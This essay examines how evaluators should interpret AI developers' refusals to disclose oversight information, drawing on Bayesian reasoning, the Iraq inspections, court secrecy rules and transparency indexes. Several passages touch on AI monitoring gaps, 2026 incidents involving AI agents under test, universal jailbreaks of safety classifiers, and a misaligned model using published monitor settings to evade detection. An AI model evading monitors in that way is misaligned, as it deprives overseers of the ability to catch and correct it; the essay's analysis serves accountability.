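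A confidential channel, which lets a developer show information to a trusted party without publishing it, should help even more. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting privately to regulators and sharing sensitive details with third parties under non-disclosure agreements. They give the example of Anthropic, which showed METR existing internal documents and answered its written and spoken questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by AI models.

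A private channel like this addresses much of the worry about competitors, but it does less for a developer whose practices would look bad to anyone. Charnock and colleagues concede that reporting little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny, and that private disclosure can't remove the risk that a regulator or assessor will find the practices concerning. The offer should therefore persuade a larger share of well-run developers than of others.

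In the invented example, suppose that offering a confidential channel cuts the refusal rate among well-run developers from 60% to 10%, while 90% of weak ones still refuse. The probability that a developer who refuses has weak oversight then rises from 39% to 79%. If the offer also persuades some weak developers, so that only 60% of them refuse, the probability is 72%. The offer changes very little if developers don't trust the evaluator to keep a secret.

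The best available clue to the refusal rate is how comparable developers behave. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says the companies also let METR publish the report without needing their approval. If a fifth company of similar size refused the same request on the same terms, it would struggle to argue that no responsible developer could agree to them. This comparison assumes that at least some of the four have good oversight, because the relevant refusal rate is that of well-run developers.

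Public silence is different from a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about most companies' internal systems. If most developers publish nothing on a point, one more developer's silence gives an evaluator hardly any evidence.

On some questions, well-run developers may refuse more often than badly run ones. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer that arranges such a test gets a list of weaknesses it shouldn't publish, while one that never tests its monitors has no list to withhold. If an evaluator asked every developer to publish its known vulnerabilities, a refusal could therefore have a likelihood ratio below 1, which would make it mildly good news. A better question would be who last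 tested the monitors, and when.

### One policy of silence is one piece of evidence

Suppose the evaluator sends ten questions, and the developer answers each with "no comment". If each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the refusals are independent, the evaluator can multiply the ratios. The product is about 58, which turns starting odds of 3 to 7 into roughly 25 to 1, or a 96% probability of weak oversight.

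That multiplication is valid only if, among developers with equally good oversight, refusing one question doesn't make refusing the next more likely. A company with a blanket no-comment policy doesn't meet this condition. Once the evaluator knows about the policy, the other nine refusals are certain whatever the oversight is like, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The policy therefore counts once, and if weak developers are 1.5 times as likely to adopt it, the probability is 39%, the same as after a single refusal. If each refusal counted separately, an evaluator could make any silent company appear to have weak oversight by asking more questions.

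An evaluator can make the same mistake when a company ignores the same survey every year, or when three newspapers each report that it declined to comment.

A refusal is stronger evidence of weak oversight when the developer answers other questions. Suppose half of each original group, 15 weak developers and 35 good ones, refuse every question as a matter of policy. The policy is not evidence either way, because both groups adopt it equally often. Of the 69 developers that refused the pipeline question, the other 12 weak ones and 7 good ones do answer other questions. If a developer answers nine questions and refuses only the pipeline question, the probability that its oversight is weak is 12 in 19, or 63%.

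A developer that answers other questions but declines three about its training pipeline may be protecting a single trade secret, so an evaluator should group refusals by their likely reason before counting them. Including a harmless question helps to identify a blanket policy. If a developer won't even confirm that its staff have a way to report incidents, its refusal to discuss human review is probably due to a general policy of not answering.

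### Iraq and the weapons inspectors

Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments took Iraq's obstruction of United Nations weapons inspectors as strong evidence that it was hiding chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. After the invasion, Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, led the later stages of the search for these weapons. He concluded, according to PBS, that Saddam Hussein "chose" not to have them in militarily significant amounts between 1991 and 2003. The UK's official Iraq Inquiry records that Duelfer left open a small possibility that some remained.

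It was reasonable to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Duelfer had expected to find more than he did. In the terms of the example, the starting estimate was high. The mistake was raising it too much because of the obstruction. How much the obstruction should have raised it depends on whether an Iraq without stockpiles would also have obstructed the inspectors.

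Iraq had several motives to withhold information. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer's finding that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. He therefore had plans and expertise to conceal even though he had no stockpiles. In testimony that Arms Control Today reported, Duelfer added that Saddam believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat by Iran and wanted to deter Iran in the future. A country without such weapons may still hope to deter an enemy by keeping the enemy unsure whether it has them.

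One Iraqi general called this strategy "deterrence by doubt", according to War on the Rocks. For months after the war, even some of the regime's own senior officials thought Iraq might still have a hidden weapons capability, although they insisted they had no direct knowledge of one.

Saddam's fear for his own safety may explain the obstruction of the late 1990s better than deterrence does. Inspectors looking for concealed weapons were investigating the security services that protected him, so he had good reason to keep foreigners away from those services whether or not they were hiding anything.

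Iraq was therefore likely to obstruct the inspectors whether or not it had weapons, which puts the likelihood ratio not far above 1. The obstruction went on for years, and anyone who treated each blocked visit as new evidence was counting the same few motives repeatedly, like the evaluator with ten refusals.

A party with nothing to hide may also have trouble proving it. PBS notes that Saddam's regime avoided keeping written records, which made even the post-war investigation difficult. A developer with no log of its code reviews has similar, though less severe, trouble showing that they took place.

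Duelfer later described Iraq's decision to admit inspectors shortly before the war as a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. This follows from Bayes' rule, because if obstruction makes hidden weapons more likely, cooperation must make them less likely, and by more if cooperation is the rarer response. Someone who treats obstruction as a sign of guilt but dismisses cooperation as a trick is ignoring evidence.

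The comparison with AI developers is limited because Iraq was a dictatorship under binding UN demands to disarm, and one case can't show how often innocent parties refuse. But it illustrates why Lord Leggatt wanted people to say exactly what they are inferring. Iraq was hiding something, but it was not hiding stockpiles. Similarly, a developer that won't disclose how much of its pipeline humans review may have sound oversight now and be hiding an unreleased product or a plan to automate the work.

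### Monitoring gaps that came to light in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed security incidents involving AI agents under test. Over the following weeks, both companies published accounts showing that their monitoring had covered only part of what their agents did. These cases are the opposite of Iraq if the companies had stayed silent about real weaknesses, which depends on what they had been asked beforehand and what they had already published.

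OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July and gave details of its monitoring coverage on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Before the incident, automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning had covered "many" of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI gave no percentages. The monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. In a technical report also released on 26 August, OpenAI explained that it had historically focused this monitoring more on coding than on research work.

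Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. It had started that review two days after OpenAI's announcement. The evaluations in question had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that its work on monitoring had "missed" evaluations, especially those involving third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

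Outsiders had already asked developers about monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report, published in May, drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their monitoring setups. METR concluded that the systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR's summary doesn't mention whether it asked which kinds of work the monitors didn't cover.

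In April, Anthropic had also published a description of its monitoring of internal coding agents. In a risk assessment that predates the disclosures, it wrote that it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring". A careful reader could tell that coverage was incomplete, but not which activities lacked it.

Neither company is known to have refused to say whether it monitored its evaluations, so the incidents can't confirm that silence is a sign of weak oversight. They are better evidence that a true account of one activity can give outsiders too favourable a picture of a company's oversight as a whole. A company can monitor most of its coding agents and still leave whole categories of evaluation unmonitored.

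An evaluator can guard against this by asking what share of all agents' work, including training runs, evaluations and tests run by contractors, the developer monitors live, and what share it checks only afterwards or never. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, but it suggests that the gap in coverage was important.

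Estimating refusal rates from these cases would be a mistake. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) caution in *Deviant Machines* that the record of the 2026 incidents includes only what was disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated and published what they found, whereas a developer that never reviewed its evaluation runs would have had nothing to report. An evaluator who marks these two companies down for their known gaps has no grounds for assuming that a silent competitor has fewer.

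The disclosures affect how an evaluator should read the next refusal. Two leading developers have now described, at least roughly, which activities their monitors covered and which they missed. They did so only after something had gone wrong, so their example doesn't show that well-run developers would volunteer this information when nothing had gone wrong. Still, a comparable developer that refuses to give even a rough description can no longer say that nobody in the industry gives one.

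## Which reasons for withholding are good ones?

A developer with good oversight can have sound reasons for refusing to answer, but a reason rarely covers everything an evaluator asked for. For example, a developer might have good reason to keep its monitoring system's code secret, but not to refuse to say whether it has such a system. An evaluator should therefore check whether the reason applies to each withheld detail.

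### Security

Suppose a developer publishes the instructions for the AI system that monitors its coding agents, along with the score that triggers an alert to a person. An attacker could build a copy of the monitor and practise against it until the attack scored just below the threshold. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) could also use such details to evade the monitor. It might find them in its training data or on the web.

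Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, while safeguards catch specific violations by hostile users or misaligned models. Publishing the written principles a model is trained on will generally not reveal any particular weakness, but describing how a monitor is set up might. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold a monitor's settings or a list of the attacks that got past it, but a poor reason to refuse to describe training methods in general terms.

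Some facts about safeguards are also safe to publish, such as how quickly staff look at alerts or when an outsider last tested the monitor, because they give an attacker little help. OpenAI has published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Coverage is harder to disclose safely, because a list of unmonitored activities would show an attacker where they could avoid detection. The developer could publish the overall share of agents' work that it monitors and show the list only to an assessor.

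Developers can improve their safeguards by showing them to qualified testers. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the UK and the US access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests and answers. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks (methods that work on almost any forbidden request), and the companies used the results to improve them. Every extra person who knows how a safeguard works adds some risk of a leak, but that hardly justifies refusing all qualified testers.

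### Trade secrets

Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers would help competitors. A detailed account of where a company uses AI in its training pipeline could reveal its methods, and information about related models could reveal a new training run long before release. They also worry that if a company announced it was shifting a lot of computing power to internal use, its competitors might speed up their own automation. This risk is a reason to tell a regulator about the shift but not the public.

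Some of these secrets are temporary. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving information about model families to auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay. If a developer says an answer would reveal an unreleased product, an evaluator can ask when the developer expects to be able to answer.

The share of pipeline changes that human experts review is much harder to justify as a trade secret. A competitor who learned that it was 40% would know something about how far the company had automated its work, but not how to do the same. Companies also publish similar facts when it suits them. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic has reported that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average. A company that publishes such a figure will struggle to argue that every figure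 about its internal use of AI would reveal its strategy.

Sometimes a developer's real reason for withholding details is fear of embarrassment. This is understandable but not a good reason, since the fear is strongest where oversight is weak. However, Charnock and colleagues, drawing on METR, warn that companies may stop looking for problems in their own governance if they must publish what they find. An evaluator could reasonably let a developer keep the findings of an internal review confidential, but still expect it to say that the review took place and who carried it out.

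### Customers, privacy and lawsuits

A company that works for an army or an intelligence agency can't publish details of secret operations, and may not be able to confirm that it has a particular customer. It can often describe the work in general terms, as Anthropic did when it publicly listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the US military's uses of Claude. It can usually describe its own rules for such customers and say whether it can see what they do with its models.

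Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason, because the developer agreed to it in a contract. The developer could ask the customer for permission to answer, or describe the case without naming anyone.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold reviewers' names, the contents of customers' conversations and personal details in incident reports. It isn't normally a good reason to withhold aggregate figures, unless a team is so small that a figure such as the error rate of "senior reviewers" might describe one identifiable person. In that case, the developer can combine figures from several teams or report a range.

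A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to withhold its lawyers' advice and to avoid public statements about the disputed events, since the other side could use them in court. But in US law, attorney-client privilege protects communications between client and lawyer, not the underlying facts they discuss. If a family sues a developer over a chatbot's advice, the case has little bearing on who reviews changes to the training pipeline. The evaluator can also ask again once the litigation ends.

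### Cost

Some answers are expensive to produce, and Charnock and colleagues note that the more complex tests of AI agents need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. They didn't analyse how much staff time and money their proposed disclosures would take, but they expect most of it to be spent at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a way of reporting on them. They think each report after that should cost relatively little for a developer that already writes up its models' safety tests. This is plausible for the largest companies, but a smaller one may not have those documents.

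A developer that finds an exact count too expensive can often estimate it from a sample. If it picks 200 pipeline changes at random and checks how many an expert reviewed, the result will be within about seven percentage points of the true share 95% of the time, however many changes there were in total. Someone could probably do this in a few days if reviews leave a record. Cost can therefore justify not running a new set of tests every month, but it doesn't justify refusing to give a rough estimate of something the company already records.

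### Not having the information

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a role, he replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). At the time of the interview, in June, the Pentagon was still investigating and hadn't publicly claimed responsibility.

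Amodei was probably telling the truth. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court in April that once the Pentagon deploys its models, Anthropic has no visibility into them, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". Newsday also reports that the company said it can't manipulate Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk, and a supplier that can't interfere with its product looks less risky.

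But even before any lawsuit, Anthropic had acted as if it didn't know how the military used its models. In January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether the operation had involved its AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) includes a similar account from a senior official. Anthropic probably wouldn't have needed to ask if it could see how the military used its models.

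Amodei also said in the Bloomberg interview that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. That is hard to reconcile with not knowing what Claude did. He may have been relying on the terms of the arrangement or on what the military had told the company, but neither would show what happened on the day. An evaluator should accept that he didn't know how the military used Claude, and treat his claim about policy as unverified.

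A human decision would not show that anyone had thought carefully, either. Manson and Chang report that US Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using a system that relies on Claude and other AI tools to help identify points of interest. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that AI targeting could become so fast that human approval would amount to a "rubber stamp".

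Anthropic says it can neither watch nor restrain its models once they are in classified use. Its ignorance of that use is a finding about oversight, though a narrow one. Anthropic can still train the models to behave in certain ways and write conditions into a contract, and the Pentagon can test them before deployment. After that, Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance depends largely on the Pentagon's cooperation. The Pentagon may supervise the models well, perhaps better than a supplier could. This also isn't evidence of how well Anthropic oversees the agents that work inside the company.

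A developer's ignorance should count against it more if it could have found out. The Pentagon's reaction to a single question suggests that Anthropic would have had trouble getting more visibility, although it still chose to supply the models. An evaluator could ask what information Anthropic tried to obtain, such as notice of serious incidents or summaries of use by category. Anthropic must know what it asked for, so if it declined to say, perhaps because the negotiations were classified, it would be withholding. A developer that has never counted how many changes its own engineers review has a much weaker excuse, because it controls the engineers and the records.

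### How courts protect secrets without losing the evidence

Courts sometimes ignore a refusal to disclose even though it might be informative. In American patent cases, a company that knowingly infringes a patent can face higher damages. Courts used to let juries infer that if an accused company wouldn't produce its lawyer's opinion on the patent, the opinion was probably unfavourable. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ended this in Knorr-Bremse v. Dana Corp. (2004) because it thought the inference distorted the relationship between lawyers and clients. In 2011 Congress added a rule, 35 U.S.C. § 298, that bars using an accused company's failure to obtain or present legal advice to prove that it infringed wilfully.

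The old inference had some logic, because a company with a favourable opinion would often want to show it to the jury. The court and Congress gave up whatever truth it contained to protect companies' freedom to seek frank advice, which they valued more. An evaluator might likewise let a developer withhold notes of internal discussions after an accident, so that engineers aren't afraid to admit mistakes. The evaluator would then leave the refusal out of the assessment, even though it might be informative.

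US federal court rules also require a party that withholds privileged documents to say so and to describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim of privilege. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, which lists details such as each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the privilege claimed. A developer could provide a similar list of the details it leaves out of a safety report.

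If a log doesn't settle the dispute and the judge reads the documents alone, nobody can point out a technical problem the judge misses. Whoever reads an AI developer's documents would need the expertise to understand them.

In federal criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets the government offer a substitute for classified evidence, such as a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge may accept it only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no substitute meets that standard and the government still won't disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss charges or decide the disputed issue against the government.

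In civil cases, government secrecy often harms the opposing party. The leading case, United States v. Reynolds (1953), arose from the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians who died sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it even to the judge. About half a century later, relatives obtained the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and contained very little about the secret equipment. A later court still refused to call the government's secrecy claim a fraud, since other details in the report might have been sensitive. Because no independent reader saw the report at the time, nobody outside the government could tell how much of it needed protection.

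### The source code in State v. Pickett

A court can also order disclosure on condition that the recipient keeps the material secret. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court explained why it preferred this to leaving secret material untested.

Two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City in April 2017, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Several DNA samples from the gun and mask were too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much better a given person's DNA explains such a mixture than an unrelated person's would. The program linked Pickett to both items.

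No court in New Jersey had yet decided whether TrueAllele was reliable enough to use as evidence. At a hearing on that question, Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, replied that the code was a trade secret in a competitive market. He thought the defence could rely on more than thirty validation studies and try the program. In Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, he later compared this to learning how a car works by taking it "for a test run" instead of studying its blueprints.

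This argument has some merit, since tests can reveal faults that someone reading the code would miss. But experts who supported Pickett pointed out that a program can give correct results on the samples in a study and wrong ones on different samples. They added that 35 of the 36 studies involved law enforcement agencies or current or former staff of the company. According to Upturn, a group that also filed a brief, every study the company and the state cited predated the version used in Pickett's case. An evaluator may face the same problem if a developer answers a question about its current system with tests of an earlier one.

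Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read the code confidentially on the company's computer, under supervision and on video, taking notes only by hand. The expert would have to give the company those notes and accept an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. The program has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin himself estimated that reading it all at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. Pickett's expert objected that he couldn't run the code or email specialists in other fields about it, and doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The company later dropped its demand for the notes but kept most of the other conditions.

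The defence proposed an order that would also have kept the code secret. It barred anyone with a commercial interest in competing software, limited use of the material to Pickett's defence and made violations punishable. But it let the expert use the necessary software and copy relevant lines into a report. The trial judge denied the request for the code, but the appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021.

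The appeals court accepted that the code was a trade secret. A party that wants to withhold information must first show that it is a trade secret, and a defendant must then show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including any expert support), how specific it is, what safeguards are available, and any other relevant factors. Pickett had met this standard. Criminal Legal News reports that the court wanted "teeth" in the protective order and mentioned suspension of licences, disciplinary action and criminal contempt as possible sanctions.

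The history of other forensic software influenced the judges. They recounted that New York City had used a program called FST in thousands of prosecutions before a 2017 review found that it didn't work as intended. They also cited coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's competitor. That example is less certain, because STRmix (2021) responded less than two weeks after the ruling that comments about its software in the case were incorrect.

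The court said that the trial judge couldn't reach an informed decision on TrueAllele's reliability without independent access to the code. It didn't infer from Cybergenetics' secrecy that the program was faulty. In effect, the state, which wanted to rely on the program, risked losing the evidence if the code stayed hidden. An evaluator who puts the burden of proof on a developer treats secrecy in much the same way.

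The comparison is limited because Pickett's liberty was at stake and the court could punish anyone who leaked the code. An evaluator can usually offer only a contract, and a developer may reasonably doubt that a lawsuit would repair the damage from a leak.

### Redaction rules for AI developers

California's SB 53 has a rule similar to a privilege log. A developer may redact the safety documents it must publish under the law, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

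The list of permitted reasons for withholding doesn't include embarrassment or cost, and it includes privacy only where another law protects it. The developer makes the first decision about what to remove, so it could still hide an awkward fact by vaguely citing trade secrets. But it has to keep the original, so a court or regulator that later obtained it could check the justification against it.

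The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, originally had a somewhat different rule. Developers could redact their safety protocols for reasons such as protecting the privacy of employees and customers, but the attorney general could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Legislators amended the act in 2026, before it took effect, to follow California's law closely, and the final redaction rule appears to be much the same.

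These laws cover documents that companies must publish, so they don't require anyone to explain why they won't answer a scorecard. A scorecard could still ask for explanations in the same form. For example, a developer might write that it has left out the score at which its monitor raises an alert because an attacker could use it, and that an outside assessor has seen the figure. This is much more useful than "we don't comment on security" and reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

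*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a voluntary code for AI safety research. The code includes a four-level disclosure ladder, meant to reconcile openness with commercial confidentiality and the danger of publishing harmful information, and a procedure for judging potentially hazardous information. The state laws let a developer redact parts of a document, whereas a ladder makes it easier to ask how much disclosure is appropriate for a particular item. Navaie designed the code for research claims, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to questions about a company's day-to-day oversight.

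Publishing a safety claim doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny and only one person coded it, but the result gives some reason not to treat published safety claims as verified.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

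An evaluator can seldom see a developer's motives, but can check four things about the reason it gives.

A reason for withholding details is more credible if the developer gave it at the time. If a company refuses to disclose something in March and first cites security in June, after criticism, it may have invented the reason in between. Anthropic's claim not to know how the military uses Claude is more credible by this test, because its question to Palantir came before the lawsuit in which the claim was useful. A late reason can still be genuine if circumstances have changed, for instance because someone has since sued the company.

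A good reason for withholding applies to the specific detail withheld, so the evaluator should ask what harm disclosing that detail would cause, and to whom. "Attackers could use it" applies to a monitor's alert threshold but not to the share of pipeline changes that people review. If only part of an answer would be harmful to disclose, the developer should be able to give the rest. A reason that would justify withholding everything about oversight is probably too broad.

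**Do comparable developers disclose the item?** Forensic Magazine notes that the makers of STRmix, a DNA-analysis program, never filed a trade secrets claim, which makes it harder to believe that any company selling such software must keep its code from defence experts. The comparison isn't conclusive, because one company may compete on its code and another on its customer service.

If a developer also refuses to share the details confidentially, worries about competitors and attackers explain less of the refusal. The evaluator should ask what terms the developer would accept, and perhaps suggest a different assessor, since a company may reasonably distrust a small organisation that has never handled secrets. The evaluator should also check the terms of any access the developer offers. Cybergenetics could truthfully say that it had offered to show its code, but its terms would have kept the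 expert from running it.

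## How do public scorecards treat what is not published?

After weighing a developer's reason for refusing to answer a question, an evaluator still has to record something on the scorecard. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose, so giving no points for silence is accurate almost by definition. The AI Safety Index grades how responsibly companies behave, and its publisher has a harder decision about how to treat silence because a company can behave well and say little.

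### A point for each disclosure

Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index between October 2023 and December 2025. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses. Each edition has 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it.

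*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company a zero on an indicator if it discloses nothing or its answer is too vague. Two members of the index's team separately decide whether the company has disclosed enough. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

A company earns a point for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. For example, it can earn one by revealing that training its model used an enormous amount of electricity. None of the 100 indicators covers what share of training pipeline changes a human expert reviews. The closest one covers whether the developer has a body that reviews important issues before model deployment.

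The team makes an exception when a company doesn't have the information. Since 2025, the company can earn the point by saying so and naming whoever does. For example, a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider may not know how much energy they used. This rule distinguishes companies that lack information from those that withhold it, as long as they tell the truth about which applies. The team also generally awards the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract.

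A company gets no points just for explaining why it withheld information. For 27 of the indicators, Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google acknowledged not disclosing information for 30 indicators, but it sometimes gave reasons specific to the question. For instance, it said that details of its training data could help someone poison the data, and that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Google's specific reasons are more useful to an evaluator, who can check whether each one fits the indicator. The team published both companies' explanations, but a reader who looks only at the total scores won't see the difference between them.

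Security was a weaker obstacle to disclosure than one might expect. Eight of the 13 companies got the point on the indicator for explaining how they prevent people from stealing their models. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

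Companies can respond to their first scores. In 2025 the team sent each company its draft report and gave it a week to reply initially, and long email exchanges and meetings often followed. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. Most of the changes came from companies engaging with the process, though a few came from the team applying its criteria more consistently. A company could therefore often fix a zero from the first draft in a few weeks.

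The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any of the three editions, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM's answers closely followed the examples in the team's reporting template, so its score partly reflects how carefully it filled in the form. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it didn't affect the scores.

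### When a company doesn't take part

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, the researchers searched the web for what companies had published. The average score was 37. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain that they then asked companies to submit their own reports because a search might miss something, it was often unclear whether a document answered the question, and searching took a lot of work.

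The average rose to 58 on the same 100 indicators. On average, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. They published it within months of receiving a specific request, so some of their earlier silence was not a settled refusal. Some of the new answers were also innocuous. For example, several companies explained that they had no wages or working conditions to report because they didn't use human labour to create training data.

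The request for reports explains only part of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. The researchers contacted 19 companies and gave no score to the five that submitted no report, so the average of 58 covers only companies willing to take part. But the change in membership can't explain the whole rise either, because the eight developers that appeared in both editions improved by 19 points on average.

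The share of contacted companies that submitted reports then fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team wrote reports for six others because it considered them too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

The remaining ten companies got no score. Some never replied, and others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. This objection is hard to accept as a general rule, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

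The no-credit rule applied to silence on individual questions, but not consistently to companies that submitted no report. Neither xAI nor Microsoft submitted one, yet xAI got 14 points and Microsoft got no score. To discourage silence, a scorecard also needs a rule for companies that decline to report, even if it only lists them next to the ones it graded.

Reports written by the team scored about half as much as those written by companies. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company writing its own report can publish facts outsiders couldn't have found, and companies that don't write reports may be more secretive in general. To separate these explanations, they looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something the team could find for itself, such as a model's terms of use. On these, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

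The companies without reports scored lower even on these six indicators, so they probably are more secretive. But their score was about three-quarters of the other group's on these indicators, compared with about half on the whole index, which suggests that much of the overall gap comes from who wrote the report. With only 13 companies and six indicators, neither conclusion is very secure.

A zero can also mean that the searchers missed published information. For the six companies without reports of their own, the team had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources as its human researchers. On average, the agent found information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. The team combined the results before scoring, but anyone who relies on a single search is likely to mark some published facts as undisclosed.

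### Did companies become less transparent?

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The team replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have in the later stages of training. The set of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports.

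Some companies did disclose less, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs put the size of its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, then stopped naming one. Meta said how many chips it used to train a model, but a year later it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. These cases are better evidence of a decline than the averages, because they compare the same company's answers to much the same question.

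A zero in this index means that the company did not publish the information. OpenAI, for example, received a zero for its computing provider, even though it obviously uses computers to train its models.

### Grading safety on incomplete evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing and three about internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

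Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, using the American grade scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The institute gave them no fixed weights for the indicators within an area, so each expert decided how much a missing answer should matter. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

The institute admits that because companies control what they disclose, it is "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation." It responds partly by choosing questions it can find evidence on. For example, companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute doesn't grade that spending and looks instead at how companies assess risks related to cybersecurity.

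Marking an item "unknown" for everyone and leaving it out of the grade is fair between companies, but if the whole industry keeps quiet about a subject, no company loses anything. The Transparency Index made a milder concession. Where companies had disclosed nothing in earlier editions, it narrowed some questions, asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. It kept other questions that no company answers, such as how far a company's training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. Every company got a zero on that question, and the zeros appear in the published scores.

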